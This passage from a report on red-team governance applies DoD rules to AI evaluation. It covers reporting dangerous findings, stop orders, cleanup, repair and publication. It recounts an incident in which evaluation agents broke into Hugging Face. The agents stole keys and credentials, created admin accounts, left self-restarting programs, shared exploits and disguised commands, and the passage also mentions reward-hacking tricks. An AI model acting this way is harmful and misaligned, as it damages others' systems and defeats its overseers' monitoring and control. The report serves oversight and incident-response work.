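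The closest government practice is the procedure for spillage. The evaluator should stop, isolate the machine and phone the provider's security contact, who can involve the US Department of Energy. Asking another model to check the answer would put the text on another company's servers. Deliberate tests of nuclear knowledge are better left to people with clearances. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration.

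A model can produce a sexual image of a child during a test of something else, and such an image requires a different approach to evidence. An Army team that finds evidence of a crime locks it away for investigators, but an evaluator who keeps such an image, or sends it to the provider as proof, may be committing a crime. An earlier section discusses who may legally test for these images.

Only one of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, the AI Incident Database, included guidance on sexual abuse material in its form, though Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If so, it directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.

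That design is sensible, but a tester who first reads the guidance with the image already on screen may make a mistake. Anyone evaluating an image or video model should ask a lawyer beforehand whom to call and what to do with the file. The test log can record the time, model version and attempt number without including the image.

### Weaknesses that several models share

A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards will often work on another's. Someone who discovers such a prompt may have to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect both. Without sharing, a weakness fixed at one company can remain at another. For example, a method for extracting training data worked on Google's models after OpenAI had patched it.

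*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel, et al., 2025) proposes that testers fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad output, testers should also state how often it appears, because a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs a different response from one that fails every time.

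Providers would offer testers a legal safe harbor and pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the organizations that can act on it, which could include other developers, companies that host models, makers of apps built on them and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. The center would set the delay for sensitive cases and could extend it if a fix took longer.

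FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it follows two years of work that included trials with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON, a hacking conference. FLARE-AI's developers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Existing reporting forms vary in length. OpenAI's form on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, but it requires six answers and shows only the questions relevant to the case. It produces a report that other organizations' software can read. Reporters can download the report and handle it themselves, or choose from dozens of recipients and send it to all the chosen ones at once.

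Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and its developers fixed the problems the researchers pointed out in those versions. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The main objection to wide sharing is that it also spreads the method of exploiting the flaw. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that reporting a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when the flaw affects many systems. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids creating one by not storing reports by default, but each recipient still gets a copy.

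The more recipients a report has, the more likely it is to leak before the flaw is fixed. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients (1 − 0.98³) and about 45% with 30 (1 − 0.98³⁰). This risk matters a great deal for a prompt that gets several models to help with a biological weapon, but hardly at all for one that makes a model rude.

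Keeping a report secret achieves little if the method is already public. People often post jailbreaks on social media, and when they do, every affected provider should get the details immediately. But only two of the 12 reporting systems, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to.

For the most dangerous methods, a coordinator could send information in two stages. It would first try the method on the models it can reach and give the working prompt only to providers whose models fail. Other providers would get a short warning about the kind of weakness and an offer to test their models, since most don't need a working attack to decide whether to ask for help. This would be slower than sending everything to everybody, and it would need a coordinator that rival companies trust.

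### What to do with each kind of finding

Government practice on collateral findings applies to AI evaluation with some changes. Like the Army, evaluators should tell the responsible people immediately and leave the investigation to them. But DoD can send a finding to an office that has a duty to act, whereas an AI evaluator often has to find a willing recipient, so the rules of engagement should name a recipient for each likely kind of finding. The Army's rule on preserving evidence does not work for images that are illegal to possess. Government practice also offers no good model for handling weaknesses shared by several providers, because nobody has authority over all the companies that need to fix them.

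The table turns these rules and practices into recommendations for someone running a model evaluation.

| Finding | Whom to tell first | What happens to the test | What to keep | Rule or practice behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a real intruder | The system owner's incident responders, through a separate channel | Pause on the affected system | Test logs, unaltered | Army rules, adapted |
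| Evidence of a serious crime | A lawyer named in the ROE; the police at once if a life is in danger | Pause where the evidence appeared | The original, locked away, unless possession is illegal | DoD and Army rules; local law for private evaluators |
| An agent inside someone else's system | That system's owner, within 24 hours | Stop the run | Logs and a list of what the agent touched | No common deadline, so the ROE should set one |
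| An unknown flaw in other software | The maker; a coordinator if several makers are affected | Pause until the agent can no longer use the flaw | Steps to reproduce it, encrypted | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure |
| Personal data in an answer | The deployer for live records; the provider for memorized data | Stop collecting examples | The prompt and the kind of data | Privacy law, which is unclear on memorized data |
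| Instructions for serious harm | The provider's contact for dangerous content | Pause that line of testing | The prompt and model version; one encrypted copy of the answer if an expert needs it | Contracts and providers' reporting channels |
| Possible nuclear secrets | The provider's security contact, who can involve the Department of Energy | Stop, and isolate the machine | No new copies; await official instructions | Atomic Energy Act; no settled practice for model outputs |
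| Sexual images of children | The authority that a lawyer identified before the test | Stop | The time, model version and attempt number; follow legal advice on the file | Criminal law; little guidance on reporting forms |
| A weakness that several models share | Each affected provider, or a coordinator | Continue within the agreed scope | The working prompt, with few recipients if it is dangerous | Voluntary reporting, including FLARE-AI |

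## Stopping a test, cleaning up and fixing what it found

Many unexpected findings are reason to pause the test. A pause protects people only if someone has the authority to order it and the order reaches the testers quickly.

### Who can stop a red team

DoD's 2024 instruction has no rule on halting a test. DoD tells teams to follow Cyber Command's standing ground rules and the ROE for each exercise, which presumably cover halting.

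In most schemes, several people can stop a test. The authorizing official can withdraw permission. A trusted agent or control team leader can pause the test if the defenders are about to do something drastic. The red team also needs the power to stop, since its members often notice a problem first. Typical stop conditions include a real intruder, damage to a service that people rely on, and contact with a system outside the scope. It is also sensible to stop if the team can't reach the person who would order a stop.

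Suppose the records system at the invented health agency slows down at 2:10 p.m. while patients are waiting. The deputy head of security phones the red team's leader, who tells three testers to stop and waits for each to confirm. At 2:16 the leader calls back to say all three have stopped. But programs the testers installed on two of the agency's machines may still be running, so the leader has to switch them off or tell the deputy where they are. The team can leave its access in place during a pause, but it has to remove everything it installed if the deputy ends the test.

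An evaluator can't rely on telling agents to stop, because an agent may ignore the message or never read it. The order has to go to the software that runs the agents, which can freeze them, cut their network connections and cancel their credentials. Even that may not be enough. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents in the July break-in set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would not necessarily have stopped those programs.

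### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the companies' early disclosures did not give the evaluation's stop conditions. It recommends stopping any run that crosses a trust boundary, "even if the behavior looks scientifically interesting".

OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that, for future runs, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning in an agent's reasoning or actions. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment sooner.

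Under this rule, staff need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. This clearly improves on the response of June 27, when the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. But the rule depends on what counts as a false alert. A tired responder could still treat "it's only our test" as proof of one, so OpenAI should require proof that the agents stayed within their authorized scope.

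The delay could also be longer than 30 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a single 30-minute window, but OpenAI's report gives a target for notifying staff and a separate limit for their decision, which would add up to an hour if both took the full time. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

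On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Less than three hours after that day's alert, agents had gained access to 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in the cloud storage OpenAI uses for them. The new rule would have paused the runs within an hour if OpenAI had treated the alert as severe.

### What agents can do in 30 minutes

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, an average of about 163 an hour, or 82 every 30 minutes.

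Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service only as a simulation. At the average rate, a 30-minute delay would have allowed about 82 more attempts, most of which would have failed.

But the agents did not work at a steady rate. The table uses the daily totals given by noze.

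| Day (UTC) | Recorded actions | Average per 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, from 2:28 a.m. | 3,779 | 88 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 24 |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 160 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 81 |
| July 13, until 2:14 p.m. | 1,130 | 40 |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 82 |

On July 11, the rate was twice the overall average and nearly seven times the rate of the day before. A daily average can also hide shorter bursts. For example, if a third of that day's actions had come within two hours, the agents would have averaged about 640 actions every 30 minutes during that time.

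Alerts are also more likely when agents are busy. If every action were equally likely to set off an alert, the daily figures alone would put the average rate at the time of an alert at about 110 actions per 30 minutes. The real rate is probably higher, because a severe alert often means that an agent has just found a way in, and activity tends to speed up after that.

The number of actions also doesn't show how much damage they do. At 4:35 a.m. on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. By 5:04 a.m., working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' message board. Even if the upload had triggered an alert immediately, staff who took their full 30 minutes would have paused the run a minute too late. The delay was more dangerous because the agents shared their work. By METR's count, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or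 roughly 290 every 30 minutes, so one agent's success soon became available to hundreds of others.

It would be safer to pause a run automatically as soon as an agent attacks anything outside its scope, and to use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. This would interrupt some harmless runs. If 19 out of 20 such alerts were false and each paused the run for half an hour, the evaluator would lose nine and a half hours of running time for every real incident. That seems acceptable when the systems at risk belong to someone else. The existing rule is better suited to ambiguous alerts, such as one triggered by an agent that writes about cheating but has not yet done anything.

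### Resetting the network

When a DoD test ends, the tested organization and its trusted agents must reset the network for the next one. DoD requires them to destroy their lists of the red team's addresses and signatures (the traces its tools leave), remove any blocks on those addresses, and report that the reset is complete to the command that defends DoD's networks. A block left in place might stop the next red team on its first attempt, making the defenders seem better at detecting attackers than they are.

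When testing agents, the evaluator also has to stop one group from using what another has left behind. In the July 19 run, agents used keys and code left by earlier ones. Those earlier agents had stolen the package server's signing key six days before the run, but OpenAI had not noticed the theft, so it had no reason to clean up.

A copy of the key was already on an outside site, so deleting the files would not have solved the problem. An organization whose key has leaked has to replace it so that every copy stops working. OpenAI says that in the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. It also began a full rebuild of the affected systems.

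Responders should save evidence before they delete anything. METR's investigation relied on a copy of the message board that OpenAI had made on July 20. The rebuild of July 6 had erased the earlier messages, and METR saw only one agent's transcript from before then, so it had much less evidence about that period. The safest order is to cut off access, copy the evidence to a place no agent can reach, replace the credentials and then delete the leftovers.

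An agent's own record may not be a reliable guide to what it left behind. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though all the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organizations may have been describing different records, but it is safest to list what agents left behind using logs they could not write to.

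Cleaning a server also does not remove what a model has learned. Some of the agents that set up a new message board after the rebuild came from a research model that had trained while agents were using the earlier one. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised collaboration.

OpenAI therefore had to deal with the models as well as the machines. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and two days later it stopped training and using the main one and the models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version that was still running. DoD has a milder form of this problem, since analysts may still remember a list of addresses after it has been destroyed.

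### From findings to repairs

The tested organization must also write a plan of actions and milestones, setting out how and when it will correct each finding. The plan goes to Cyber Command with the report on the test. DoD's cybersecurity service providers, the teams that defend its networks, check that the repairs worked.

The organization can remediate a weakness, mitigate it or accept the risk. Suppose the health agency's red team gets into the records system through an old login page. The agency could remove the page. If one clinic still needs it, the agency could limit access to that clinic's computers. Or the chief information officer could accept the risk for two months until the clinic gets new software. The plan should give each choice an owner and a date, because otherwise a risk accepted temporarily easily becomes permanent.

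A 2020 audit by DoD's inspector general, a follow-up to its 2012 report on red teams, found that DoD organizations did not consistently fix the weaknesses that red teams had found or include the unfixed ones in their plans. For US Southern Command, a regional command, the inspector general recommended ranking every unfixed weakness by risk, dealing with the most serious ones immediately and listing the rest in a plan approved by the command.

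DoD wrote the 2024 instruction partly to fill the gaps the audit identified. Every DoD component must now have a single office that tracks findings and repairs, and a process for directing money to the most dangerous weaknesses. Cyber Command must work with the components on a process for tracking repairs until they are complete.

These changes are sensible, but they do not show that the repairs are happening. An undated page from the Department of Defense (DoD) inspector general lists four of the audit's recommendations as open. One is the recommendation to Southern Command. The other three are for DoD to work out how many red teams it needs and how to staff them, set basic training standards, and identify a basic set of tools. An open recommendation can mean that nobody has done the work or that the inspector general has not yet confirmed it.

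### Flaws that nobody can patch

A programmer can usually find the lines of code that cause a software flaw and change them, and a tester can then check whether the attack still works. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows which ones to change to remove one unwanted behavior without changing the rest.

Suppose testers find that the furniture shop's agent gives an improper refund in 2% of attempts when a customer claims to be a lawyer. The provider could train the model on examples of refusing these requests. The model might still give improper refunds to people who claim to be accountants, or start refusing lawyers who have a genuine complaint.

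OpenAI has the same difficulty with cheating. It says it has fixed the vast majority of the tricks it has caught models using to earn rewards, but that new ones get through as tasks and models become more complex. Users also sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so it is hard to train a model to avoid only the bad ones.

Developers therefore mostly reduce the harm a flaw can do. The shop could require a person to approve refunds to anyone who threatens legal action, and limit the total the agent can pay out in a day. In OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review actions that need extra permissions and block the risky ones. When OpenAI tried this reviewer on a set of runs from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A new kind of attack might be harder for it to recognize.

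Such measures cost money for as long as the model is in use, whereas a software patch is mostly paid for once. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, according to The Next Web. A developer under pressure to save money might be tempted to cut the monitoring after a few months without incidents.

If no other fix is good enough, the developer can withdraw the model or delay the next one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models while the company strengthened its research systems and monitoring. At the time, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

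An action plan for a model flaw should record how often the flaw appears, which measures limit the harm, who pays for them and what would lead the developer to withdraw the model. It should not mark the flaw as closed just because the original prompt no longer triggers it.

### When to test again

A DoD team can retest a repaired login page once and be fairly sure of the result. A flaw that appears only some of the time takes many more attempts to retest. If the shop's agent still gave improper refunds in 2% of conversations, a retest of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of showing no improper refunds (0.98⁵⁰). With 150 conversations, the chance would fall to about 5%.

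The retest should include the original attack and new versions of it that the developer has not seen. If the developer trains the model or a filter on every example in the test, a good score may show only that it has learned those examples. Testers should also try some ordinary requests, in case the fix has made the agent refuse honest customers.

The test is worth repeating whenever the model, its instructions, tools, permissions or filters change, and also when a new attack is published, even if the system hasn't changed. OpenAI also argues for regular automated tests of the surrounding infrastructure, because several small changes over a few weeks can combine to open an unintended gap.

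Some problems appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave a limited number of staff a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs, then restored access for a limited group. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good example to follow when retesting after an incident, because the company changed the test as well as the system before anyone used the model again.

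### Who controls publication

A red team's client normally decides who sees the results. This is reasonable when the report describes unfixed weaknesses in the client's own network, but harder to defend when a test has harmed outsiders, who need to know what happened and whether it could happen again.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR published the main terms of the arrangement.

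| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behavior, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI; nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later |
| Left out | The safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's response and how training produced the behavior |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no use of the main research model |
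| Redaction | METR could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Payment | None, but METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis |

OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the published text points out.

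Critics said the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They also doubted that an investigation could be independent when the company could redact the findings and refuse to invite the investigators next time. METR partly concedes this point. It says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from asking for outside help, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

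Another objection is that the AI agents that read most of the records for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A model from another company would have been better for at least some of the checks, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules allowed it.

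There is still a good case for some redaction. A full account could reveal unrepaired flaws, working credentials or the names of people whose accounts the agents had misused. Companies also have trade secrets, and few would open their records to investigators who could publish everything. METR learned much that outsiders would otherwise not know, including how many agents had joined the attack and why.

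The narrow scope probably did more damage than the redactions. No outside investigator examined why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June, so the public has only the company's account of that decision. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would involve tracing the behavior to particular training runs and assessing whether the planned remedies would work.

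A company should be able to remove specific kinds of information, such as details of unrepaired flaws, personal data and trade secrets, as long as the published text marks each removal. A neutral person who has seen the full version could settle disputes. The investigators should have the final say on emphasis and conclusions. The two sides should agree on these terms before an incident, when neither knows what the findings will be.

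The procedures for ending a test apply to AI evaluation with some changes. Stop orders have to work without the agents' cooperation, and a reset has to cover models as well as machines. Action plans are still useful, but the usual practice of closing a finding after a patch does not work for flaws in the model itself. The client's control over publication also no longer holds once a test has harmed someone else.
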